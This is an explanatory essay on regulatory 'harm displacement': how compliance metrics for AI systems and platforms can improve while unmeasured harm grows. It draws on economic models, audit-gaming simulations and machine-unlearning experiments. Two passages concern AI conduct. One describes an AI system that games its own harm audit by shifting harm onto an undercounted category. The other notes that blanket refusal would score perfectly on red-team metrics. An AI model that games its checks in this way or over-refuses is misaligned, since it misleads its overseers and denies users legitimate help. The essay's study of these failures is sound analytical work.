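# How AI rules can be met by moving harm instead of reducing it

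## What it means to meet a requirement by moving the harm

Several proposals for regulating AI would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A developer could avoid such a law by building several smaller models, each under the limit, and combining their outputs. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford University policy brief, gives this as an example of the evasion that thresholds can encourage. A regulator who counted the models above the limit would find none and record a success, even though the combined system could be as dangerous as the single large model that lawmakers had in mind.

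Many rules for AI systems and online platforms can be met by moving harm instead of reducing it. Officials want less of some harm, such as discrimination or the spread of illegal material, but they can rarely observe all of it, so they check something they can count. The compliance metric is the quantity that a regulator, a court or someone applying a standard checks to decide whether a firm has met a requirement. Displacement occurs when the same intervention reduces measured harm and increases unmeasured harm. The displacement rate is the rise in unmeasured harm divided by the fall in measured harm.

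Suppose a rule cuts measured harm by 50 units but raises unmeasured harm by 40. The displacement rate is 40/50, or 80%. The net gain is 10 units, although the official figures show an improvement of 50. The net gain equals the fall in measured harm multiplied by one minus the displacement rate. The table below applies this formula to five possible outcomes of a rule, all starting from 100 units of measured harm and 100 of unmeasured harm.

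| Outcome | Measured harm after | Unmeasured harm after | Displacement rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement | 50 | 100 | 0% | 50 |
| Partial displacement | 50 | 140 | 80% | 10 |
| Full displacement | 50 | 150 | 100% | 0 |
| More harm than before | 50 | 170 | 140% | −20 |
| Diffusion of benefits | 50 | 90 | −20% | 60 |

The last row shows diffusion of benefits, which is the opposite of displacement because harm also decreases in places the rule did not target. Measured harm ends at 50 in every row, so nobody could distinguish these outcomes using only the compliance metric.

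The inputs to this calculation are hard to get. Both kinds of harm have to be measured in the same unit, and it is not obvious how many wrongly refused medical questions do as much harm as one leaked medical record. The rate should also count only the rise in unmeasured harm that the rule caused. If unmeasured harm would have risen by 15 units without the rule, only 25 of the 40 units count, and the displacement rate drops from 80% to 50%.

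### Where the harm can go

Harm can move to other people. Donald Campbell, a psychologist who wrote about how governments evaluate social programs, described an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

Harm can move to other products or providers, as with the group of small models. This can happen even if the regulated firm does nothing wrong. If a platform removes a certain kind of content, its users may post the same material on a smaller platform that nobody monitors.

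Meeting a requirement can also replace one kind of harm with another. Privacy rules often limit how much personal data an organization may collect. Guha and colleagues noted that, as a result, US federal agencies have lacked the demographic data they need for legally required equity assessments. The limits reduce a privacy risk but make discrimination harder to find. The brief contains no estimate of how much discrimination went unnoticed, so the example shows a plausible way for harm to shift but not how important it is.

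A developer can also move harm to a later date by holding back a risky feature until a required assessment is over. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of audit that bear on EU technology law. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems undergo a conformity assessment, a check against a specification, standard or regulation, before they go on the market. Researchers and civil society groups mostly audit systems after release.

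Finally, cases can drop out of the count. Campbell reported that police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve, sometimes failed to record complaints, or waited to record them until they had solved the crime. Each unrecorded complaint moves one unsolved crime from the measured total to the unmeasured total, so the displacement rate is exactly 100%.

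### What does not count as displacement

Gaming means deliberately improving a metric without improving what it stands for. The developer with several small models is gaming the threshold, and this causes displacement. The platform whose users leave for a competitor may have removed the posts in good faith, but harm still moved. Gaming can also occur without displacement, for instance when a firm tunes its product to the questions on a test and changes nothing else. Bad faith and displacement therefore need to be established separately.

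A firm that meets a requirement by moving harm can pass an honest inspection. This differs from non-compliance, such as keeping data the firm had to delete or sending a regulator false figures, which a competent inspection would expose. Enforcing the same metric more strictly would not remove the displaced harm and could displace more.

Critics of a rule can also mistake a real but partial improvement for displacement. In the first row of the table, unmeasured harm is 100 units both before and after the rule takes effect, so the rule displaced none. Someone who looked only at the 150 units of harm that remain might conclude otherwise. To show displacement, an investigator needs evidence that unmeasured harm rose and that the rule caused the rise. A rule that displaces harm may still be worth having, since even at a displacement rate of 80%, a fifth of the measured improvement is real.

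### Four kinds of requirement

Erasure rules, such as the right to erasure in EU data protection law, let people have their personal data deleted. The simplest way to measure compliance is to count the records deleted on request. If a model has already learned from the data, developers can try machine unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. They can then run a membership inference attack, a test meant to detect whether a given record was in the training data.

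Content-removal rules require platforms to take down illegal or prohibited material, often by a deadline. The usual measures are the number of items removed and the share removed on time. Neither includes copies that appear on other services.

Bias audits compare how a system treats different groups. In hiring, auditors count how many applicants of each sex or race the system selects. Hartmann and colleagues pointed out that these audits address discrimination on protected attributes such as race, age and gender, and that other harms, like poor quality of service, may need audits with a different scope.

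Red-team thresholds set a score that a model must reach on tests in which people or programs try to make it produce harmful output. Some are numerical refusal thresholds. Testers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. This rate does not include over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have a perfect rate.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

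Bias audits in hiring have the longest legal history of the four. Their usual metric is the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

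Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The employer in the example has a ratio of exactly 0.8 and passes; with 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines that contain the rule in August 1978, in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The wording is now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The EEOC enforces US law against job discrimination, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how that law may apply to selection tools that use AI.

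In July 2026 the EEOC announced that it planned to rescind the federal guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. The underlying law would remain in force, so an employer whose selection procedure causes a disparate impact would still have to prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Some states and cities, including New York City, also require bias audits of automated hiring tools, so the impact ratio will probably outlast the federal guidelines.

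An employer that selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men. It could raise that ratio to about 0.8 in three ways. It could select ten more women. It could select 13 fewer men, since 30% divided by 37% is about 0.81. This is leveling down, which means making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off with no gain to the other. Or it could advertise the job differently, so that 25 of the women it would have rejected never apply and it selects 30 of 75 women, or 40%. Only the first change gives more women jobs. The second moves a loss onto men, and the third removes 25 women from the count.

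Something similar can happen in a selection process with several steps. The regulation allows agencies, in certain circumstances, to have an employer evaluate the individual steps. If agencies look only at the overall result, an automated screening tool can reject a disproportionate share of women as long as a later interview stage selects enough women to offset it. Guha and colleagues had a different complaint, that a strict algorithmic version of the 80% rule may resemble a quota, which antidiscrimination law has disfavored. They called this a regulatory mismatch, a poor fit between a rule and the harm it is meant to remedy. A mismatched rule may fail to help without making anything else worse, in which case it does not displace harm.

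### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two older ideas often come up in discussions of metrics that go wrong. The first comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about the trouble UK authorities had operating a new approach to monetary policy that they had adopted in 1971. According to *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the old statistical relationships could be expected to weaken somewhat after the oil shock and property crash of the early 1970s, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed, as a humorous aside, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The original paper is in print as Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

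Campbell stated his law in the mid-1970s, in a paper on how the United States assesses planned social change. He argued that the more officials rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure people face to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors' pay depended on pupils' gains on achievement tests. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

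Displacement is a narrower claim than either law. Whenever harm moves out of a metric's range, the metric becomes a worse guide to total harm, so displacement is one of several ways a relationship of Goodhart's kind can break down. The Texarkana scores, for example, stopped being good evidence of learning, and that would be true even if no pupil learned less than before. Neither law specifies who or what is worse off after the metric improves, or by how much. A claim of displacement must specify both, so it is harder to establish and easier to refute. If investigators look in the likely places and find that harm there stayed level or fell, the claim fails for those places.

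### The argument that risk-based regulation displaces harm

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a white paper from the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, makes the broadest version of the claim for AI. It criticizes risk-based regulation, which sorts AI systems into risk categories and imposes heavier duties on the higher ones. Paz argues that such regulation assumes that officials can list the harms in advance, that causes and effects are stable, and that the rules will not much change how the system behaves. Those assumptions are defensible where a system is fairly closed and its actors are tightly regulated, but AI developers and users adapt to the rules. Heavier duties on high-risk systems give firms a reason to split or rebrand a system so that it falls below a threshold, to shift functions to another company or country, or to pass the risk to customers. Risk then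 moves from regulated to unregulated domains, from visible to opaque actors, from centralized to decentralized infrastructure, and from technical failures to organizational ones.

Paz argues from incentives and does not measure harm before and after any rule. The incentives are real, and the small-models example rests on the same reasoning. But moving harm also costs money. Splitting a model may make it worse, and leaving a large market to avoid its rules is expensive, so for some firms the cheapest response will be to reduce the harm. The argument does not show how often that happens, so it gives no reason to expect a displacement rate of 80% rather than 8%.

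Paz also maintains that displaced harm tends to escape ordinary monitoring. That may be right, and it would explain why there is little data, but there would also be little data if little harm had moved. The further claim that finer risk categories and better metrics cannot solve the problem seems too strong, because a wider metric would capture some harm that previously went unmeasured. Firms may adapt to the new metric too, but whether they can move as much harm the second time depends on what the metric covers and how costly the remaining ways of moving harm are.

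## Mathematical models of metrics that can be met without reducing harm

Paz's argument from incentives did not establish when a firm would move harm and when it would reduce it. A mathematical model can show which a simplified firm would do, because the model must specify what the firm gains, what each action costs and what the regulator can see. Economists built the oldest model discussed here to explain how employers pay people, and it applies to regulation with few changes.

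### An agent with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants an agent to do several things but can measure only some of them. In most earlier models the agent had a single task, so a larger reward produced more work and there was no other task to neglect. The paper introduces its model through the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

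A firm facing a compliance metric is in much the same position as the teacher. Let t1 be the firm's effort to reduce the measured harm and t2 its effort to reduce an unmeasured harm. Suppose the two efforts together cost it

½(t1² + t2²) + ½·t1·t2

The first part of the formula makes each additional unit of effort on a task harder than the last. The second part makes work on one task harder when the firm does more of the other, as would happen if the same engineers had to do both. The firm earns a reward, a, for each unit of t1. It also has a fixed motive worth 1 for each unit of t2, perhaps from professional pride or fear of bad publicity. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers will teach some thinking skills without extra pay. Without its own motive, the firm would do nothing about the unmeasured harm, so a metric could not make it do less.

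The firm adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two equations:

t1 + ½·t2 = a

½·t1 + t2 = 1

When the reward is 1, both efforts are 0.67. When the regulator raises the reward to 1.5, effort on the measured harm (t1) doubles to 1.33 and effort on the unmeasured harm (t2) halves to 0.33. A legal minimum has the same effect. If the law requires t1 to be 1.33, the second equation still gives t2 = 0.33.

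The firm has given up half a unit of t2 for every unit of t1 it added. The effect on total harm depends on how much harm a unit of each prevents. If a unit of t2 prevents as much harm as a unit of t1, the displacement rate is 50% and the higher reward still reduces total harm. If a unit of t2 prevents twice as much, the rate is 100% and total harm stays the same. If it prevents more than twice as much, total harm rises even though the metric improves.

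The "half" comes from the cost formula. In the general model, it is how much extra work on the measured task raises the cost of one more unit of the unmeasured task, divided by how much extra work on the unmeasured task raises that same cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the measured task is worth less than this ratio times the value of the unmeasured task, the best reward for the measured task is negative, even though the employer wants that task done.

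The two tasks do not always compete. A firm that builds a good log of its system's decisions to pass a bias audit may also find it easier to spot other faults. Changing the coefficient of the last term in the cost formula from +½ to −½ represents this case. The same increase in reward then raises t1 from 2 to 2.67 and t2 from 2 to 2.33, which is diffusion of benefits. Without the last term, t2 does not change. The model therefore predicts displacement only when the two kinds of work draw on the same scarce time or money and the metric covers just one of them.

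Holmstrom and Milgrom also modeled an extreme case in which a contractor remodels a home. The customer can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor puts no effort into these. The contractor cares only about the total time spent. Any bonus for punctuality would then draw all of the contractor's effort to it, so the best contract pays a fixed sum and no bonus. This supports the critics of test-based pay, but it is harder to apply to regulation. Fixed pay works in the model because the contractor is happy to do a certain amount of work anyway and will divide it as the customer asks. A regulator that dropped its metric would be relying on firms to be as willing to do the work and to divide it as asked.

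### Safety work that moves to another firm

An AI product often passes through several firms before anyone uses it, and a rule can change which of them does the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use. In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer brings the product to some level of safety, the specialist can raise it further, and each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two firms share.

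Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each firm's cost is the square of its contribution. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49, the floor Laufer and colleagues use in their example. The product already exceeds this floor, but the developer stops contributing because the specialist must now meet it whatever the developer does. The specialist adds the whole 0.49 and barely breaks even. The product complies with the rule, but its safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245.

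A lower floor can reduce safety by more than the fall from 0.5 to 0.49. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the floor, so safety can fall by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that for every revenue split that gives both firms a share, some floor lowers safety. They also proved that a floor at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety. Floors on both firms can raise safety much further. For example, if the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation, because each can count on the other's contribution.

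### Scoring the versions of a post

In both of these models, the metric is accurate about what it covers. But many metrics depend on an automated classifier, and a firm may be able to change the score without changing even the harm the metric is supposed to cover. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, studied this problem for platforms that recommend content. A platform may hold several versions of the same item, such as a video with different thumbnails or a post and its paraphrases. If the classifier gives some versions lower scores, the platform can improve its audit result by recommending those.

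The auditor must first decide which versions count as the same. In Burnat and Davidson's scheme, the auditor publishes the kinds of change it will consider, such as different spellings or captions, and a checklist of features that must stay fixed, such as whom a post attacks. Reviewers then rate how confident they are that two versions have the same meaning. Pairs above a published confidence level are linked, and linked versions form a group. In an example using HateCheck, a public collection of test cases for hate-speech classifiers, one group consists of four sentences that express hatred of women in different words.

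Each version has a classifier score between 0 and 1. The direct metric is the average score of everything the platform recommends, and the platform passes if this average is no higher than a set budget. Harmful exposure is the share of recommendations that really are harmful.

Burnat and Davidson's main example contains four harmless items and three harmful groups, each with an original version and an altered one. In the first harmful group, the original scores 0.95 and the altered version 0.15. A platform that recommends only the original fails an audit with a budget of 0.20. It passes if it switches entirely to the altered version, but all of its recommendations are still harmful. The metric falls by 0.80, and unmeasured harm rises by the same amount, from 0.05 to 0.85. The displacement rate is 100%, as it was when Campbell's police departments left complaints unrecorded.

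The general proof requires only that the classifier give different scores to two versions in a group. A platform can then move recommendations from one version to the other, which changes the metric but leaves the mix of content, judged by meaning, the same.

The repair is to give every version the highest score that any version in its group received. In the first harmful group, both versions now score 0.95, so switching between them doesn't change the score. Burnat and Davidson proved that this is the mildest repair of its type, because any scheme that gives a group's versions the same score and never lowers a version's original score must give them all at least the group's highest original score.

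The repaired metric also puts a ceiling on harm. In the example the three harmful groups have top scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90, so every harmful recommendation adds at least 0.85 to the total from which the auditor calculates the average. The average must therefore be at least 0.85 times the harmful exposure. Turned around, this gives

harmful exposure ≤ repaired metric ÷ 0.85

With a budget of 0.20, harmful exposure can be at most 0.20/0.85, or about 0.235. For the direct metric, the same calculation must use the lowest score of any harmful version, 0.10, which gives a cap of 0.20/0.10, or 2.0. This cap has no effect because exposure cannot exceed 1 anyway.

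The table compares the two metrics with a third, which gives each version its group's average score. The last two columns show the results when the platform picks the mix that is most valuable to it, for example in viewing time, among those that pass with a budget of 0.20.

| Score given to each version | Cap on harmful exposure | Exposure under the platform's best mix | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
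| Its own | 2.0 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| Its group's average | 0.421 | 0.146 | 0.683 |
| Its group's highest | 0.235 | 0.074 | 0.672 |

The caps hold regardless of the platform's goals, but the exposure figures depend on the values Burnat and Davidson assigned to each item. With the repair, the platform gets about 18% less value than it could under direct scoring, so it would have reason to lobby against the repair.

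The ceiling is only as good as the classifier and the groups. If the classifier gives every version in some harmful group a low score, taking the highest does not help. One such group with a top score of 0.05 would raise the cap to 0.20/0.05, or 4. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting groups like this separately as uncertified. Grouping errors matter too, because a chain of plausible links can join two versions that differ in harm. The full bound therefore adds an allowance for error:

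harmful exposure ≤ (repaired metric ÷ lowest top score of a harmful group) + error allowance

An error allowance of 0.05 would raise the cap in the example from 0.235 to 0.285. The auditor cannot set this allowance from reviewers' average rate of disagreement. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmful version in a thousand as harmless, the average would be very low, but the platform could recommend only that version. The auditor has to check each version or limit the chance of error for each one. Grouping can also count harmless content as harmful. A news report placed in the same group as the hateful post it quotes would receive the post's high score, and the platform would have a reason to stop recommending it.

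Burnat and Davidson repeated the comparison on 500 randomly generated catalogs, again with a budget of 0.20. Harmful exposure under the platform's best mix averaged 1.00 with direct scoring and 0.116 with the repair, differing by more than 0.76 in every catalog. This consistency is weaker evidence for the repair because they gave every harmful group a low-scoring version that was also slightly more valuable to the platform. A further test took its groups from HateCheck but still used invented scores. In that test, the repair cut exposure from 0.472 to 0.172.

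### Audits repeated over time

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a proportion in each of 12 rounds, equivalent to six years of half-yearly reports. A higher proportion is better for the firm. The firm also chooses how many of 1,000 people the report covers. The auditor checks some rounds and knows the true proportion in those.

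The firm follows one of five reporting strategies:

- It delays, reporting the figure from two rounds earlier.
- It adds a constant 0.05 to the truth, as a firm might by settling on one favorable definition.
- It shops for definitions, calculating five versions of the figure each time and reporting the highest.
- It drops people from coverage when the true figure is below 0.40, reporting on 100 people instead of 1,000, and also adds 0.05.
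- It times its exaggeration, telling the truth in rounds it knows the auditor will check and adding 0.05 in the others.

The auditor allows for random error, so it flags a report only if the gap between the reported and true figures is larger than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the reported proportion and n the number of people covered. For a reported figure of 0.5, the permitted gap is about 0.031 with 1,000 people and 0.098 with 100. An exaggeration of 0.05 is too big for the first limit and well inside the second. By covering fewer people, the firm makes its report less precise, and the auditor's rule then excuses a larger error.

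Burnat and Davidson measured the misreporting in two ways. The first measure multiplies the number of people in the report by the size of the gap, and sums the results over the rounds that the auditor did not check. The second does the same for people the firm left out, but over all 12 rounds. The table gives average results when the auditor checks every third round. Rounds are numbered from 0, and runs in which the auditor never flagged the firm count as 12.

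| Firm's strategy | Round of first detection | Misreporting inside the report | Misreporting affecting people left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6.4 | 163 | 0 |
| Constant exaggeration | 2.0 | 400 | 0 |
| Shopping for definitions | 2.7 | 375 | 0 |
| Dropping people from coverage | never | 39 | 534 |
| Exaggerating only between audits | never | 400 | 0 |

With constant exaggeration, the first account, which covers people inside the report, comes to 400 (8 unchecked rounds × 1,000 people × 0.05). When the firm drops 900 people, that account shrinks to about a tenth of its size and the second grows to 534. An official who looked only at the people inside the report would see a large improvement. Dividing one change by the other would not give a sound displacement rate, because the accounts cover different numbers of rounds, and Burnat and Davidson warn against adding them together. The accounts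 also measure misreporting rather than injury, so they show a shift in where the errors fall but not whether total harm rose or fell.

Checking more often would not solve the coverage problem, since a firm that reports on 100 people can pass even if the auditor checks every round. A minimum sample of 500 catches that firm at the first check, but it would also flag a firm that really had only 100 people to report on. Another policy starts with two scheduled checks and switches to checking every round once the auditor sees a gap above 0.04. Under constant exaggeration, this policy halves the misreporting inside the report, from 400 to 200, but the firm that drops people still escapes formal detection, and the account for people left out stays at 534. That account also stays at 534 with the minimum sample, because the simulated firm doesn't change its behavior after the auditor catches it.

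Keeping the audit schedule secret helps prevent a firm from timing its exaggerations to avoid audits. When the firm knew which four rounds the auditor had picked at random, the auditor never caught it. When the auditor kept the choice private, Burnat and Davidson tried two substitute strategies for the firm, exaggerating in every round and guessing the schedule. The auditor detected both in all 30 simulated runs, the first at round 1.3 on average and the second at round 2.1.

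The simulated firm has no profits and does not choose its strategy, so the simulation does not show that a real firm would find these tactics worthwhile. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a separate model to examine the firm's motives. An AI vendor decides how open to make its system to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm, and its customer decides how closely to monitor the system after buying it. More openness than the customer requires costs the vendor money and produces evidence that a regulator could use against it, so the vendor provides only the required minimum. A customer that cannot easily switch vendors can do little about problems it finds, so it monitors less, which weakens the vendor's reason to reduce harm.

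In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, harm has a 60% probability if the vendor does nothing. When the vendor meets the openness requirement, the probability falls to 37% if switching is hard, 27% if it is easier, and zero if independent audits are added to easier switching. In the first two cases, the vendor meets a visible requirement but leaves much of the original harm in place, which they call proxy compliance. This is not displacement, because the model has no second place for harm to go.

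### An audit with the wrong weights

An audit that covers several kinds of harm needs a weight for each. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) considers an AI system that audits its own possible actions on four kinds of harm and takes the one with the lowest weighted total. The system can always refuse the request, so the action it takes is never more harmful than refusing under the audit's weights. It could still be more harmful than refusing under the weights that the affected community would choose.

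In a simplified case with two harms, the audit counts only deception, while the community cares equally about deception and the waste of shared resources. An action that reduces deception by 2 and increases waste by 3 scores +2 in the audit and −1 for the community. The displacement rate, using the community's weights, is 150%. If the audit had given waste more than two-thirds of the weight of deception, the action would have failed the audit.

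Lewis-Sandy treats each set of weights as an arrow and measures disagreement by the angle between the arrows. Beyond a critical angle, the audit no longer guarantees that the community won't lose, though a loss isn't certain. The tangent of the critical angle is the improvement along the audit's arrow divided by the size of the change at right angles to it. Here the tangent is 2/3, which makes the critical angle about 34 degrees, and the two sets of weights are 45 degrees apart. If the action had changed only deception, the mismatch in weights would have done no damage.

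The losses can also build up over many small steps, each of which improves the system's audit score and slightly worsens a harm the audit undercounts. Users may still prefer the system if it is useful enough to them, since the harm falls on others. Once everyone in the model has adopted it, they have no alternative to compare it with, and nothing corrects the weights. That last result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, which leave out the journalists, courts and elections that real communities have.

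### From possible to likely

A single worked example is enough to refute the claim that a better score must mean less harm. The proof about versions of a post applies more widely, to any platform where harmful versions with the same meaning get different scores. Anyone relying on such a platform's score would have to show that the platform did not exploit the difference, or use a metric that gives those versions the same score.

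None of these models estimates how often firms actually exploit such differences. To apply the two-task model to a bias audit, an investigator would need to know how much the audit raises the cost of a firm's other safety work. Applying the post-scoring model would require the scores that a real classifier gives to real paraphrases. Burnat and Davidson took neither their catalogs nor their simulated reporting histories from a platform's records, and they say that their benchmark does not estimate how common its tactics are. Running 500 or 5,000 more catalogs would not help, since they would be generated from the same assumptions.

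The models also leave out some of the places harm can go. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* explicitly excludes movement between platforms, and its cap of 0.235 applies to the harmful share of one platform's recommendations. Suppose that platform makes 1,000 recommendations a day and cuts the harmful ones from 300 to 200, but users who miss the material find it on a rival service, which then makes 100 more harmful recommendations a day. The first platform meets the cap and its improvement is genuine, but the displacement rate is 100%. Laufer and colleagues model two firms, but the firms work on the same product and no user leaves for a competitor. Estimating movement between platforms requires data from both, before and after the rule.

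## Laboratory experiments on erasing data from models

Erasure is one of the few requirements for which researchers can measure both the harm removed from some people and the harm shifted to others. They can train a model, delete some of the records, retrain it and test every remaining record. Several teams have done this and found that deleting some people's data can make other people's data easier to detect.

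### What European law asks of a trained model

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data without undue delay. The right has exceptions and applies only in certain cases, such as when someone withdraws the consent that the organization relied on. Erasing a record from a trained model is harder than deleting it from a database, because training spreads each record's influence across the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

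*Opinion 28/2024* (2024), issued by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting anyone's personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so a developer whose model met this standard could argue that the model held no personal data to erase.

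In July 2026 the EDPB put two further drafts out for consultation. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply to AI models and call for testing. But *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the guidelines do not explain how to design a re-identification test or how far to trust its result. The guidelines also do not say what would satisfy an erasure obligation.

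The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), acknowledges that with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. Its most detailed advice is for developers who accidentally collect sensitive data, such as health information. They should delete it from their datasets when they find it or when the person makes a plausible request, filter the model's outputs, and consider unlearning in the longer term. Until then, a developer could follow this advice while the information remained in the model's weights. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the EDPB did not always adjust its requirements to the limits it acknowledged.

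Organizations have trouble with erasure even without AI. National authorities examined how organizations handle erasure requests, and the EDPB published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). According to *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, some organizations anonymized data instead of deleting it, often so weakly that someone could still re-identify the people in it. This is closer to non-compliance than to moving harm.

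### How membership inference became a test of erasure

Membership inference attacks work because models tend to respond differently to examples they trained on. In one of the strongest, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, the attacker trains many "shadow" models on random subsets of similar data, some including the target record and some not. The attacker measures how confidently each shadow model classifies the record, which gives one range of confidence for models that trained on it and another for models that did not. The attacker then queries the target model and checks which range better fits its confidence on the record.

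Two rates describe how well this works. The true-positive rate is the share of training records (members) that the attacker correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly flags. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, with a true-positive rate of 1.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The attacker flags 150 members and one non-member. The attacker's overall accuracy is only 50.7%, barely better than guessing, but nearly every flag is correct, so the overall figure understates the risk to the 150 people whose records were correctly flagged.

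If unlearning works, a membership inference attack should succeed no more often on an erased record than on one the developer never used. Researchers therefore score unlearning by the attack's success rate on erased records, where lower is better. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) observes that this has been the attacks' main role in unlearning research, and reports that unlearning can remove the targeted data without making the model generally resistant to such attacks. A score calculated only on erased records would not show whether the other records had become more or less exposed.

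### The privacy onion effect

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured that change in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, giving each model a random selection of about half the images. They then used the Likelihood Ratio Attack to work out how exposed each image was. After deleting the 5,000 most exposed images, which were mostly atypical or mislabeled, they trained new models on images drawn from the remaining 45,000 and repeated the attack.

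Before the deletion, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack found 1.5% of all training images but only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed ones. If the deletion had no side effects, the attack should still have found 0.1% of those 45,000 afterward, but it found 0.6%. Overall privacy improved by a factor of about two instead of the expected fifteen, and the images that stayed were about six times as likely to be found as before.

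These figures give only a rough displacement rate because they are rounded. Scaled to the full collection, 1.5% of 50,000 is 750 detected images. The 45,000 safer images account for 45 of these, which leaves about 705 among the 5,000 that Carlini and colleagues deleted. After the deletion, 0.6% of the remaining 45,000 is 270, a rise of 225. The displacement rate is 225/705, or about a third, if every detected image does equal harm. An auditor who tested only the deleted images would record the fall of 705 but miss the rise of 225 among the remaining images.

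Among other explanations, Carlini and colleagues ruled out noise in the exposure scores, which could have made some of the 45,000 images look safe by luck. Scores from two separate sets of 100,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998, and the two sets agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The team also ruled out the possibility that a smaller training set had exposed every image more. When they deleted 5,000 random images instead, or the 5,000 least exposed, the attack worked about as well as it had on the full collection.

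The team also tested whether a model has room to memorize only so many odd images, so that deleting 5,000 freed up space for others. They replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labeled ones from a different collection, which should have filled the space again, but this did not significantly protect the original 45,000. Finally, CIFAR-10 contains many near-copies, which can make one another harder for the attack to detect, but the effect persisted after the team removed 5,275 duplicates.

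They favor the explanation that outliers hide other outliers. An unusual image stands out less when the training data includes similar but even more unusual images, and it stands out more once those are deleted. To test this, the team took ten images whose exposure had risen most, leaving out any with duplicates. They measured exposure as the attack's advantage, which is twice its success rate minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Deleting all 5,000 images had raised the average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only 25 images, chosen separately for each target, raised it by 0.22, more than half of that increase.

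The same procedure added only 0.08 for ten targets picked at random. For ten of the safest images, it raised the advantage from 0.02 to 0.14. The displaced harm therefore falls mainly on people whose data is already somewhat unusual and resembles the data of those who left. An attacker could also exploit this by asking for particular records to be deleted to expose someone else. The attacker would need to know which records to choose and be able to get them deleted, and the experiment tested neither step against a real service.

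### Deeper layers and before-and-after comparisons

In *The Impact of Generalization Techniques*, Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024) deleted three successive sets of 5,000 training images, retraining the model after each deletion. They measured exposure with the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random image from the training data above a random image from outside it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC stayed level or fell slightly. The models became less accurate, and on a deliberately biased version of CIFAR-10, removing outliers could make their predictions more biased. The team suggested that the deletions had hurt accuracy for underrepresented groups.

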